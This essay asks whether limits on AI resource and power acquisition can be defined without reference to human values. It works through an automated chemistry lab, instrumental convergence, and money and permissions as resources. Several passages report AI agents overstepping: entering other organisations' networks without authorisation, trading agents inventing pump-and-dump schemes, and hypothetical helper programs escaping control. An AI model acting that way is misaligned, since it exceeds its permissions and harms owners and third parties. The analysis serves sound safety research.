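# Defining resource and power limits for AI without reference to human values

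## Why limits on acquisition might avoid mentioning human values

AI safety researchers have proposed many ways to limit what a system may acquire while it works on a task. A designer might cap the electricity or money that the system spends, keep it off other computers, or penalise it for gaining influence that the task does not require. The researchers worry that resources and power help with almost any goal, so a capable system could gather them to pursue a goal that looks harmless.

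Human values are hard to write down, and a system that has to learn them may learn them wrongly. A rule such as "use no more than 20 kilowatt-hours" can be stated without mentioning them. If every worthwhile limit could be stated that way, designers could restrain a system without first teaching it what people care about. Electricity is an easy case, though, and it is much less clear that limits on money, passwords or influence can be defined the same way.

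A computer system runs an automated chemistry laboratory and must make 10 grams of a compound. Its designers gave it detailed knowledge of reactions and equipment but deliberately left out any models of people, so nothing in it represents what a chemist or a supplier wants. Suppose it does one of the following during the job.

- (a) It draws far more electricity than planned.
- (b) It orders extra reagent on account.
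- (c) It stores a password to a supplier's system.
- (d) It starts a helper program on another machine.
- (e) It spoils a shared stock and gains nothing by it.

The laboratory's owners would probably object to all five acts. A limit on acquisition should cover (a) to (d). Act (e) causes damage without gain, so a rule that prohibits the others may well allow it.

The entry *Behaviorist genie* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes this type of system as an AI whose designers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than a short approved list allows. Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, but its designers would have to solve most of the other safety problems, including how to make an AI accept correction.

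### How a modest goal can reward acquisition

The usual reason to expect acts like (a) to (d) is instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described this as the thesis that some means raise the chances of success of an agent (a system that chooses actions to advance a goal) "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that these means are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list includes resource acquisition, self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better reasoning and better technology.

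Even an agent with a limited goal may have a reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers an agent that has only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less confidence than the one before, but if checking has no drawback for the agent and no other action has higher expected utility, it has a reason to check again and to gather whatever that requires. The same applies to a goal of making ten grams of a compound, because every balance has some error and a second balance would always add a little confidence. Bostrom also warns that the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't let us predict an agent's particular acts, because a clever agent may find routes that its designers never thought of. This is a reason to limit some quantity that many different acts would increase,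 rather than simply list forbidden acts.

In the formal version of the argument, a state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including what each flask holds, what is in the store, and which programs are running. An action takes the system from one state to another. A reward function represents the goal by assigning a number to each state, or to each state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The optimal value of a state is the largest total reward that any policy can achieve starting from that state, usually with later rewards counting for less.

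Suppose the laboratory system receives a reward of 1 for every hour in which the flask holds 10 grams, and 0 otherwise, and that each hour of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. If the compound can be ready in two hours, the optimal value is 0.9² + 0.9³ + …, which comes to 8.1. If extra reagent allows a route that takes one hour, the sum starts at 0.9 and comes to 9. The extra reagent is therefore worth 0.9, even though the reward function has no term for reagent.

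*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a general form of this argument. If an agent gets more policies to choose from, and the old ones keep their values and carry no new penalty, the best value it can attain cannot fall, because the best of a larger set is at least as good as the best of any part of it. The conditions matter because acquiring resources takes time and money and may provoke a response from others. Many resources are also useless for the goal at hand, so more is not always better.

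Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the inference that agents will pursue something because it is useful. He splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. Goal Realization holds that certain means would raise the chances of success for many goals. Goal Pursuit holds that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Fears that AI will permanently disempower humanity depend on a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that agents would seek these means to such a degree that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the leading arguments do not establish this claim.

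In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) models ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing the goals at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. The same idea underlies POWER, a formal measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may predict little, since we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The claim predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

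The case for a limit does not depend on who is right in this dispute. The laboratory's owners have reason to cap reagent orders even if no AI ever seeks to disempower anyone, because a bug or a badly chosen reward could make the system order too much. Thorstad himself describes an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys. It learned to collect keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. He thinks this shows little about more capable systems, because the agent was very simple and a language model trained on vast amounts of text can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sound moral reasons.

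That reassurance does not apply to the laboratory's system. Scruples about other people keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, but the system is designed to have no human moral opinions to draw on. So his objection is weakest for the kind of system that would most need a limit stated without reference to human values.

### The case for leaving people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons to build such a system. It uses "human models" to mean learned models of what people prefer or approve of, and models that imitate other parts of human thinking.

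One reason is that people could check the system's work more independently. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. People test its designs on invented city data, and the designs look good. This is decent evidence that the designs work if the AI has no model of human judgement. If it has one, its search may have drifted towards whatever wins approval, and a design that merely looks good may be easier to find than one that works. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies past tests instead of the material, whose score still rises but becomes a worse measure of what the student knows. Some of the problem remains without human models, because engineers who repeatedly reject and debug versions of the system also slowly select for versions that only look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker than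 the pressure inside the system's own search.

Leaving out human values could also reduce the harm from bugs. Suppose someone gets a sign wrong, so that the system maximises what it should minimise. A system meant to solve puzzles would be bad at puzzles, but one with a detailed model of human preferences could do far more harm, and Kumar and Garrabrant think the very worst outcomes depend on information of that kind. A good psychological model of the operators would also help a system manipulate them, by predicting which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant also mention that outsiders could threaten the things people value to extort a system that cares about those things.

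Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use. Somebody has to turn a useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to people, and explicit specifications tend to leave out things that people care about. "Make 10 grams" does not specify the purity, the deadline, who bears the expense, or which by-products may go down the drain. Even an abstract puzzle reveals some information about the people who set it, and modelling humans may be the best way to perform well at many tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant count impact measures, which score how much a system changes the world, among the methods that do not rely on human models. But they add that such measures make most sense for agents acting directly in the real world, and that those agents are likely to need human models. This is awkward for the laboratory, which is already partly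 in that position because it places orders with suppliers.

Unlike the laboratory system, today's language models learn from human text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes their training corpora as containing "a great diversity of human perspectives, goals and values". A system without human concepts is therefore a design option, not the current norm. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in computer-generated virtual environments would be less likely to produce models of humans than training on human text and video. Still, a limit that works without human concepts would also work on a system that has them, just as an electricity meter gives the same reading whatever draws the current.

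### Value-neutral and value-laden

A rule or quantity is value-neutral if one can determine it without information about what humans want. A category is value-laden if nobody can find its boundary without a lot of information about human goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, explains the difference with an AI that must cure cancer without any important side effects. One cure raises the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, which probably matters little. Another raises serotonin by 5 per cent, and the patient's emotional state changes significantly. Most people would call that important. Both effects are 5 per cent changes in body chemistry, and an AI could predict each of them perfectly without being able to tell which one is important, because the difference lies in what people care about. More knowledge of biology would not settle it. (Yudkowsky's own response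 is to aim at a broader category, such as any impact at all, which may be simpler to describe than bad impact.)

The five acts fall at different points between these poles. Electricity in (a) is close to neutral, since a meter measures it and the plan gives a figure to compare it with. In (b), the mass of reagent on the shelf is just as measurable, but "on account" refers to a debt, which exists because a supplier keeps records and other people honour them. The password in (c) is a few bytes, physically no different from a note of the compound's melting point. The helper program's processor time in (d) is easy to measure if somebody has decided to charge it to the laboratory. "Spoils" in (e) is the most plainly value-laden word. One mixture has become another, and only the people who were relying on the stock can say that the earlier mixture was the good one.

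### Where a limit sits and where judgement enters

A designer can put a limit in the system's objective or in its surroundings. The objective can include a penalty for each kilowatt-hour used, so that the system weighs electricity use against finishing the job. Limits in the surroundings include a circuit breaker that trips, a supplier that refuses orders above a credit line, and a firewall that blocks connections to other machines.

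A term in the objective that penalizes power use can affect which plans the system looks for, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh an ordinary penalty, and a sign error would turn the penalty into a reward for using power. A circuit breaker limits power whatever the objective is, even if the objective contains mistakes. However, it doesn't remove Bostrom's reasons for expecting the system to seek resources. If more current would raise the optimal value, so would a way around the breaker, so the designers need to anticipate every other way the system could get power.

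Human judgement can enter either sort of limit in three places: what the rule counts, what the count includes, and how high the cap is. With electricity, somebody chooses to count kilowatt-hours instead of peak load or cost, presumably because they care more about total consumption than about overloading a circuit or the size of the bill. Somebody decides whether to include cooling, the power that the helper program in (d) uses on another machine, or the power used to make the reagent in (b). Somebody also sets the cap at 20 kilowatt-hours rather than 200, which involves a view of how much a 10-gram batch is worth.

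A system can follow a resource limit without modeling people. Engineers can make the choices behind the limit in advance and give the system only a meter and a number, which it can keep to without representing why that number was chosen. The rule is then value-neutral, even though the people who wrote it had reasons for it. This is harder when engineers cannot settle a choice in advance. To cap "access" the way they cap electricity, they would have to specify which strings of characters count as access, and the supplier can change which ones do by resetting a password.

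## What makes something a resource

A cap on electricity works because the designers have already chosen electricity as the thing to limit. A general limit on resources needs a way to decide what else counts as a resource, and a system without models of people must be able to apply it. There are three definitions, and they classify some ordinary things differently.

### Stocks, wants and functions

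The simplest definition of a resource is a list of physical stocks, such as tonnes of coal, litres of solvent and kilowatt-hours. Economists who worried about running out of minerals thought in these terms. In 1913, L. C. Gray wrote that minerals are "absolutely limited in supply and nonrestorable" and that the United States could already make a rough inventory of its own (quoted in *Resourceship*, Bradley's 2007 critical history of mineral economics). Applying such a list requires no value judgements, because anybody with scales and a meter can check it.

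Treating a resource as a fixed quantity has been a poor guide to what people would be able to use. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons treated England's coal this way, assumed that demand would grow by 3.5 per cent a year, and predicted a threatening rise in fuel costs within a century. According to Bradley, growth in demand fell below 1 per cent a year after 1900 and inflation-adjusted coal prices hardly changed. Jevons scarcely imagined that other fuels would replace coal.

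The economist Erich Zimmermann made wants and abilities part of the definition of a resource, and his slogan was "Resources are not, they become". In *World Resources and Industries* (1933, revised 1951), which Bradley quotes, he wrote that before people appeared the earth had fertile soil, coal beds and oil pools but no resources. In his view, a material is only "neutral stuff" until somebody wants it and knows how to use it.

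On the functional definition, a resource is anything that increases what an agent can bring about. This keeps Zimmermann's emphasis on abilities but applies to any agent, not just people. Zimmermann's definition is value-laden because deciding whether a drum of reagent is a resource requires knowing what people want. Under the functional definition, whether the drum is a resource for the laboratory system depends on what that system could do with it.

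### Why an indifferent agent strips a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the functional idea into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, each with a state at every time step. In the laboratory, the flask could be one region and the storeroom another. At each step the agent picks one action for every region, and a fixed rule determines the region's next state from its current state and that action.

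The agent also holds a pool of resources. At each step it divides some of the pool among the regions and may leave the rest idle. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there. A second rule determines which resources come back after the action. An action can consume resources, returning less than the agent put in, or produce new ones. The next pool consists of the idle resources and those that came back. Halting needs no resources, so the agent always has at least one available action.

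In this set-up, a resource is an item that affects which actions are available, and it need not be matter or energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can therefore treat a technology as a resource by including an item that the agent needs to perform a certain conversion.

A plan is a complete sequence of actions and allocations. It is feasible if the agent has what each action requires when it takes that action. The reward function scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores, and the agent follows a feasible plan with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if every final state of that region gets the same score.

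One might expect an agent to leave alone a region to which it is indifferent. The argument against this goes as follows:

1. Let *u* be the best total the agent can get elsewhere without taking anything from the region.
2. Suppose that some course of action in the region gives back everything the agent puts in, and something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually repay the energy spent on making them. Suppose also that this needs only resources that the rest of the plan leaves idle.
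3. Suppose the extra makes possible a plan elsewhere that is worth more than *u*.
4. The region's own score cannot fall, because it is constant. So taking the extra and using it elsewhere beats every plan that leaves the region alone, and every optimal plan takes something from the region.

The result is weaker if the extra resources are useless elsewhere, since at least one optimal plan still takes them but others may not. If the agent cares a little about the region, the result holds as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the difference between the region's best and worst scores.

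Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its reward is the number of 1s, with some regions counting for more than others. Suppose region A is 0000 and counts fully, while region B is 1010 and counts for nothing. If the agent leaves B alone, the best it can do is burn two cells of A to flip the other two, ending with two 1s. If it burns all of B, it can flip all of A and end with four.

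In general, if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as B has cells, every optimal plan burns all of B's cells or all but one. Giving B some weight doesn't preserve it either, because the agent would then turn B's cells into 1s or burn them, leaving at most one 0. Someone who had arranged B as 1010 for a reason would lose the pattern with or without that weight.

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that even with plentiful energy elsewhere, an agent would still strip a region whenever doing so yielded more resources than it used up. They cite an estimate that sunlight alone brings about 10⁷ joules a day, or nearly 3 kilowatt-hours, to each square metre of land. They accept that an agent would trade with people as long as trade brought in more than taking by force.

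The proof is sound, but it covers an agent that knows all the rules and always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no practical system can do this, and that the model may be of little use for predicting which plans a limited system would find.

### When acquisition does not pay

The model depends on the earlier point that extra options cannot lower the best attainable value while the old ones keep theirs. If *F* is the set of feasible plans, *F*′ a larger set that contains all of *F*, and *V*(*p*) the value of plan *p*, this is the inequality

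max *V*(*p*) over *F*′ ≥ max *V*(*p*) over *F*.

The left side is strictly larger only if some new plan is better than all the old ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that resources are "never detrimental". This is correct within their model because the agent can leave an unwanted item unused without penalty, delay does no harm when only the final state counts, and no rival responds to what the agent holds.

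None of these is guaranteed in a laboratory. In the earlier example, where each hour of delay multiplied a reward by 0.9, extra reagent allowed a one-hour route and raised the optimal value from 8.1 to 9. If the reagent costs more than 0.9 in the same units, buying it leaves the system worse off. Buying it also leaves the system worse off if it has to wait two hours for the delivery before starting the one-hour route, because the total is then 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …, or 7.29. The supplier or the owners might also respond to the order by shutting the job down, so that it earns nothing. If the probability of this is *q*, the expected value is 9(1 − *q*), which is below 8.1 when *q* exceeds 0.1.

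The inequality still holds when options involve cost and delay. Being able to order reagent never lowers the best attainable value, because the system can decline to order, although actually ordering it can. But people may also react to the mere existence of an option. A supplier that finds its password in the system's memory may block the account even if the system never logs in. Ordinary orders then fail too, so the old plans lose value and the inequality no longer applies.

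In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans models an AI that starts with no ability to take things from others and has to spend resources to acquire it. The AI ends up taking everything if, at every level of strength, the extra holdings are worth more than the extra resources it spends to become that strong. If the spending required rises faster than the gains, it may stop partway.

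Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares omits breakdown, error and dependence on others. A real machine needs spare parts and electricity from a world it only partly understands, so looking after the agents around it may be its safest course. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that this is a good argument against suddenly killing everyone but not against gradually automating people away. Another commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, pointed out that a system with a poor understanding of what it depends on might consume it. Ignorance could therefore make a system gentle only if the system knows it is ignorant, and it would be unwise to rely on this in place of a limit.

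### Oil, uranium, waste heat, information and a rival's mistake

Whether crude oil is a resource for an agent depends heavily on the agent's equipment. A laboratory with a still can separate crude oil into solvents, so the oil enlarges what it can do. A laboratory without a still may have no use for the same oil unless it can sell it, and a sale depends on a buyer and on money. A list of their stocks would have the same entry for both. Zimmermann would consider laws and government policies as well as equipment, since they help determine which oil fields people develop.

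Glassmakers coloured glass with uranium long before anyone got power from it, so it was a resource to them, but not as a fuel. Zimmermann listed nuclear energy among the things that had become resources in his own time. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, uranium would count as a resource from the start, because their agent knows all the rules and its plans already include any feasible path from the ore to a reactor. A functional definition for real systems therefore has to specify what the agent knows and how much time it has to learn more.

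A list of resources can also count things that are of little use, such as waste heat. If the list counts joules, the warm air leaving a laboratory counts the same as the electricity that came in, although hardly anything can run on the warm air. The functional definition gives a better answer, but that answer depends on the surroundings, since the same air is useful if the next room is cold. Some physicists have developed formal theories of resources for cases like this. The X cells in the Bit Universe are the extreme case, because the agent can get nothing more out of them.

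A list of physical stocks omits **information** or counts it only as memory. The functional definition easily includes it, because a system that knows the compound's melting point can skip a trial run. This fits Zimmermann's view that most of humanity's resources come from knowledge and ingenuity. But information fits awkwardly into the model, where the agent must divide its pool among regions without overlap. The agent therefore cannot apply one recipe in two regions at the same step, whereas a real system can follow one recipe at ten benches.

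The functional definition may be too broad, because it would count a rival's mistake as a resource. Suppose another team accidentally cancels its booking for a shared instrument. The laboratory system can now finish sooner, so the cancellation has increased what it can bring about, but the system did nothing to acquire the cancellation and cannot store it. A limit that counted every favourable change against the system would penalise it for luck. A workable limit would have to count what the system takes, in this case the instrument time, and not the other team's error.

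Applying the functional definition to these cases requires a description of the agent's abilities and surroundings and some decision about goals, but no information about what people value. If a resource is anything that adds an option, almost everything is a resource, because even a grain of sand gives the system one more thing it could move. If a resource has to raise the best attainable value, the definition must specify the goals. Extra reagent helps a system that makes a compound but not one that only keeps a water bath at 40 degrees. A designer can choose a range of goals without knowing which of them people care about, so the definition can remain value-neutral. But two collections of resources may each serve goals that the other does not, which is one reason to expect the kind of trouble Tarsney found in ranking options by power.

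Because abilities are part of the definition, a stronger system has more resources around it even if its surroundings haven't changed. Gans's paperclip-making AI can at first use only certain metals. It can then invest in technology that makes other materials usable, and it keeps investing until spending one more unit yields only one more unit of usable material. The economist Hill (1990), in *Resources, Resistances, and Economic Growth*, extends Zimmermann's view similarly, arguing that every innovation redefines both resources and "resistances" (things that get in people's way) and can turn a resistance into a resource.

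A list of stocks goes out of date when the system learns to use something that isn't on it. Suppose the designers cap fresh reagent and catalyst, and the system then works out how to recover catalyst from the waste drum. The drum's contents were waste when the designers wrote the list, but are now a supply that the cap doesn't cover. A list of broad quantities such as energy and mass would go out of date more slowly than a list of named chemicals, but it would be less specific about which uses matter. The functional definition doesn't go out of date, but it gives the designers nothing to measure. Zimmermann admitted that his own functional view would seem to turn the concept of a resource into "an elusive vapor".

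### Having, using, controlling and destroying

Even with an agreed definition of a resource, a limit has to specify what the system may not do with one. The system *has* a resource if it is in the system's pool, even if the system never does anything with it. It *uses* a resource by employing it in an action. It *controls* a resource if it can determine whether and how anyone uses it, even if someone else holds it. It *destroys* a resource by making it unusable for everyone.

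Some definitions count only a narrower kind of use. SUMO, a published ontology for computers, defines a resource as something that a process uses and changes, such as soap that someone carves into a gun. A process uses an instrument without changing it. In this sense, a laboratory's reagent is a resource, but a supplier's password is not, because logging in doesn't change it.

| Act | Having | Using | Controlling | Destroying |
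|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Draws far more electricity | No | Yes | No | Yes, since it ends as waste heat |
| (b) Orders extra reagent on account | On delivery | When it goes into the flask | Once the supplier sets it aside | Not by ordering it |
| (c) Stores a supplier's password | Yes | At login | Of whatever it opens, while it works | No |
| (d) Starts a helper program elsewhere | No | Yes, the other machine's processor | If it can direct the helper | No |
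| (e) Spoils a shared stock | No | No | No | Yes |

A cap on holdings would not limit the electricity in (a), because the system never stores any. A cap on use would let the system stockpile reagent and keep the password indefinitely. A cap on control would cover (b), (c) and usually (d), which are probably the acts that would worry the owners most, but control is the hardest of the four to measure.

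Act (d) shows why. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by starting other, specialised AIs. He argues that a paperclip-making AI would not start one whose purpose is to gather power, because the stronger helper could take its resources. Ngo, in his reply to Neyer, expected an AI to trust copies of itself far more than the rest of the world. If Gans is right, starting a helper might leave the system in control of less than before, and a rule that applies only to what the system controls would miss a helper that had escaped its control. It would be simpler to count starting the program against the system's limit, whoever ends up directing it.

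Act (e) brings in nothing new, so under Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results, their agent has no reason to do it. An agent with rivals could benefit, since ruining a competitor's stock may leave more customers for itself. A ban on destroying things would cover (e), but it would also prevent the system from making the compound, which uses up reagent. A narrower rule could limit each named stock's loss of quantity and purity to what the reaction requires. The system could follow that rule without knowing who was relying on the stock, provided somebody had named the right stocks in advance.

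## Money, ownership and permission as resources

Designers can name reagent and catalyst in advance and weigh them afterwards, but they cannot weigh the credit that pays for the reagent or the supplier's permission to log in to its ordering system. Credit and permission are institutional resources, which are useful only because people or organisations recognise them. A system would need some way to represent them before it could follow a rule about them, and philosophers disagree about how much that requires.

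### How a delivery becomes a debt

Anscombe (1958), in *On Brute Facts*, asked what makes it true that she owes her grocer for potatoes. She ordered them, he delivered them, and he sent a bill. She argued that the debt is nothing more than those events, but that they amount to a debt only where people have institutions such as buying and selling. Someone who says "I owe the grocer" takes those institutions for granted without describing them.

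The same order, delivery and bill would not create a debt if they were part of an amateur film, even if the actor later ate the potatoes because the grocer didn't want them back. Conversely, a customer who loses everything and goes to prison still owes the money, although he can't pay. Anscombe thought that nobody could list all the exceptions in advance, because one can always imagine a further circumstance that changes the case. A designer who tried to define "debt" as a particular sequence of messages and deliveries would have the same trouble.

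For Anscombe, a fact is brute only in relation to some other description. Leaving potatoes at a house is brute relative to supplying them, since a grocer who left them but had arranged for someone else to collect them soon afterwards would not have supplied them. Supplying them is brute relative to the customer owing money for them. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, instead divides facts into two fixed kinds. Brute facts, such as that there is snow near the summit of Mount Everest, exist without human institutions, while institutional facts, such as that a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill, depend on them.

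Searle's formula for institutional facts is "X counts as Y in context C". For a dollar bill, X is the piece of paper that the government's printing bureau issues, Y is money, and C is the United States. Rules of this form make new activities possible. People could drive before anyone told them to keep to the right, but nobody could play chess before it had rules.

Whether a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill is a matter of fact, and a bank clerk can check it. But Searle argues that no physical or chemical description could define "money". He describes a customer who orders a beer in a Paris café, drinks it and leaves some coins. The restaurant owned the beer, not the waiter. The restaurant's owner needs a licence, and the customer may sit there only because he entered France legally. A record of every movement of the glass and the coins would contain none of these facts.

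### Six institutional resources

The table applies this to six things that a laboratory might have.

| Resource | What a physical inventory would show | What makes it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | Printed paper | Sellers accept it as payment |
| Account balance | A number in a bank's computer | The bank pays out, and sellers accept transfers |
| Title deed | A document or an entry in a register | Courts and neighbours treat the holder as the owner |
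| Password | A few bytes | The supplier's computer accepts it |
| Reputation | Scattered memories, emails and reviews | Suppliers expect the laboratory to pay, so they give it credit |
| Legal right | A contract or licence, or nothing at all | Other people comply, or officials make them |

Searle's formula works best for the banknote, where there is an obvious object to count as money. Smith and Searle (2003), in *The Construction of Social Reality: An Exchange*, disagreed about other cases. Barry Smith argued that a blip on a bank's disk represents money but is not itself money, since nobody can buy anything with the blip. Likewise, a deed records ownership and an IOU records a debt, and many debts have no paper record. Smith imagined a Dutch painting found in a family's cellar 90 years after its owner met the family's representatives. A long investigation confirms that the painting belongs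 to the family, which means the family also owned it during all the years when no document showed this.

Searle replied that he meant the formula as a reminder, not a definition. A status can outlast the event that created it, as when a promise made on Tuesday still binds on Wednesday. A corporation may have no physical form at all. This reply creates as much difficulty for a designer as the objection does, because if a right can exist with no object behind it, a complete inventory of objects can still omit that right.

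Legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) apply similar ideas to AI agents in *How to Count AIs*. They point out that many economic activities are restricted. Some investments are open only to accredited investors, and operating heavy machinery may require a licence. Permission to do such things helps an agent achieve its goals, so they write, "Rights, in other words, are a resource". This fits the functional definition of a resource.

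Arbel and colleagues see instrumental convergence as a reason for hope, because if agents need resources, whoever controls the resources has leverage over them. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and make contracts, and people harmed by its agents could sue it for its assets. This leverage requires only that an agent recognise that it needs resources to achieve its goals. By the same logic, an agent could have a reason to acquire a right without knowing what a right is.

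### A rule the system cannot represent

The laboratory's designers therefore face a dilemma if they want to tell the system not to acquire money. If they give it the concept of money, they have to include a good deal of information about people that they left out on purpose, such as who accepts what as payment and who owes what to whom. If they leave the concept out, they cannot state the rule to the system, but the system can still use money. It only has to learn that sending a certain string of characters makes a drum of reagent arrive two days later, much as it learns that heating a flask makes the solvent boil.

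Perhaps an AI system could learn the concept of money by observing for long enough how people use it. Searle thinks that outward behaviour is not enough, because a description of what people do with money leaves out the structures that make the behaviour possible. Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *What is Money?*, think there is nothing to find beyond actions and incentives. They replace Searle's formula with "S is incentivised to act in manner Z towards X". For example, a traffic light is an object that drivers have an incentive to stop at when it is red.

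In one explanation of how money arises, three people barter on an island where nobody smokes. Alex, who used to ask for a chicken in exchange for three shirts, announces that he will now accept 20 cigarettes instead. If Bob and Carol believe him, they have a reason to accept cigarettes too, because they can trade them to Alex for shirts. Their acceptance gives Alex more reason to continue, and cigarettes become money without any collective decision. A threat could also start the process. If Alex demanded one cigarette a month from each of the others and punished anyone who didn't pay, they would have a reason to get cigarettes.

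If Smit and colleagues are right, money is less mysterious than Searle suggests and closer to something the laboratory's system could learn. But they accept that it makes sense to talk about incentives only where it makes sense to talk about beliefs and desires. On their account, a system with no models of minds would still lack the concept of money and have only the surface pattern, in which signals go out and goods come in. On either theory, that pattern is enough to use money but not to follow a general ban on it.

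Listing the physical forms of money would not solve the problem either. Even a list of every official note and coin would leave out the cigarettes and tinned mackerel that prisoners have used as money.

### Ordering, logging in, owning shares and borrowing

In act (b), the system orders reagent on account and a drum arrives. Nothing leaves the laboratory in return, so a system that tracks only matter would record a pure gain. If it kept ordering, the drums would eventually stop coming. It could then learn to treat the credit line as a tank that empties with each order and refills when the owners pay. That model would be good enough for planning, but it would omit the owners' debt to the supplier. It would also go wrong in cases like Anscombe's film. If the supplier were giving away samples that week, the same message and drum would create no debt.

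A system that has learned only which signals bring goods would have no reason to prefer an honest order to a forged one if both got a drum delivered. Smith imagines a forger who floods Albania with fake dollar bills. People there accept them, but an American bank would quickly find that they are not dollars. For the system, a fake note would differ from a real one only in how often it brings goods.

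Act (c), storing the supplier's password, shows the difference between access and permission. Arbel and colleagues describe a household that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. A swarm of agents does this by using known weaknesses and default passwords to get into nearby networks, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. The networks are technically accessible, but the access is unauthorised and therefore a felony under US law. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Those agents lacked permission, which a physical meter can't detect. The password in (c) has the same bytes, and the login succeeds, whether the supplier issued it to the system or to a chemist who has since left.

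Ownership can also become more valuable when nothing physical changes. Suppose the laboratory owns 100 shares in a supplier and the price doubles from $10 to $20. The laboratory could now sell them for $2,000 and buy twice as much reagent as before. If the designers had capped the value of its holdings at $1,500, the system would now be over the cap without having done anything, which is the same problem as penalising it for a rival's mistake. A cap on share purchases avoids that, but it would also ignore a price rise that the system caused. Arbel and colleagues cite work by David Byrd on trading agents that, without being asked, developed pump-and-dump strategies, in which a trader drives a price up in order to sell.

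Borrowing and taking can look identical. Suppose the system's robot arm removes a bottle from a neighbouring laboratory's shelf on Monday and puts back a full one on Friday. Whether the system borrowed the bottle or took it depends on whether the neighbour agreed. Watching for longer doesn't settle this, because a borrower who never returns the bottle still owes it, and a thief who returns it still took it without permission. A rule that every removed bottle must come back would limit the damage, but it would allow secret removals and forbid gifts.

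### Limits that refer to a record

The best reply to the dilemma is that people have already done much of the translation. Banks keep ledgers, suppliers list accounts with their credit limits, and administrators list who may open which file. In a later article, Searle calls language the fundamental social institution and argues that money, private property and government seem impossible without it. This may be partly why these institutions produce so many written records, which a machine can read without understanding them.

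Designers can replace "do not acquire money" with "the total in this column must not exceed 200", and "do not use a password without permission" with "use only credentials listed next to your own identifier". These rules are value-neutral in the same way as a cap on kilowatt-hours, although people chose the columns and the number 200.

Arbel and colleagues describe how this could work for a group of agents. Each A-corp would have a secret cryptographic key, and an AI holding it could issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. One token might let its holder inspect network settings but not change them, and another might allow purchases of up to $100. The company's bank would check the token's signature and whether the payment was within the token's limits. The bank would not need to know which AI held the token or whether the same AI had used it the day before. Each action would leave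 a signed entry, so investigators could trace a purchase back to a token, a company and a human owner.

Most of the technology for limiting and cancelling permissions already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegated access to online services, uses tokens whose "scope" limits what the holder may do, and a companion standard covers how to cancel them. If a thief steals an employee's laptop, the company can cancel its token without changing anyone else's login.

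Companies have begun to write spending limits for AI agents in this form. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released in September 2025, attaches an allowance to a purchase. The allowance specifies a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant and an expiry time, and the payment provider issues a token that works only within those terms. An agent could comply by comparing a few numbers and codes. However, the allowance covers a single checkout, so limiting total spending still requires somebody to add up the purchases.

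Records deal well with most of the cases above. The supplier can refuse an order that would take the laboratory over its credit limit. An access list shows whether the supplier issued a password to the system or to someone else, although the bytes are the same either way. A sign-out sheet shows whether someone borrowed a bottle or stole it, provided people use the sheet. The record of the shares contains both the number held and the price, so the designers can decide in advance which one the limit should use.

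### What the records leave out

The system could still trade without using any account. It might give another laboratory an hour on its spectrometer in return for a litre of solvent, and the ledger would show no payment. Favours are even harder to record. If the system regularly fixes errors in another team's scheduling software, that team may later let it jump the queue, although nobody agreed to an exchange.

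Agents blocked from using official money may also turn to substitutes. Smit and colleagues report that the designers of large online games could not stop players from trading or developing their own money, and now issue official game currencies. When Argentina's currency collapsed in 2001, cities, local governments and a shopping centre issued more than a dozen new kinds of money. Agents that trade with one another often enough might similarly settle on a substitute, perhaps credits for processor time, that a cap on dollars would not cover.

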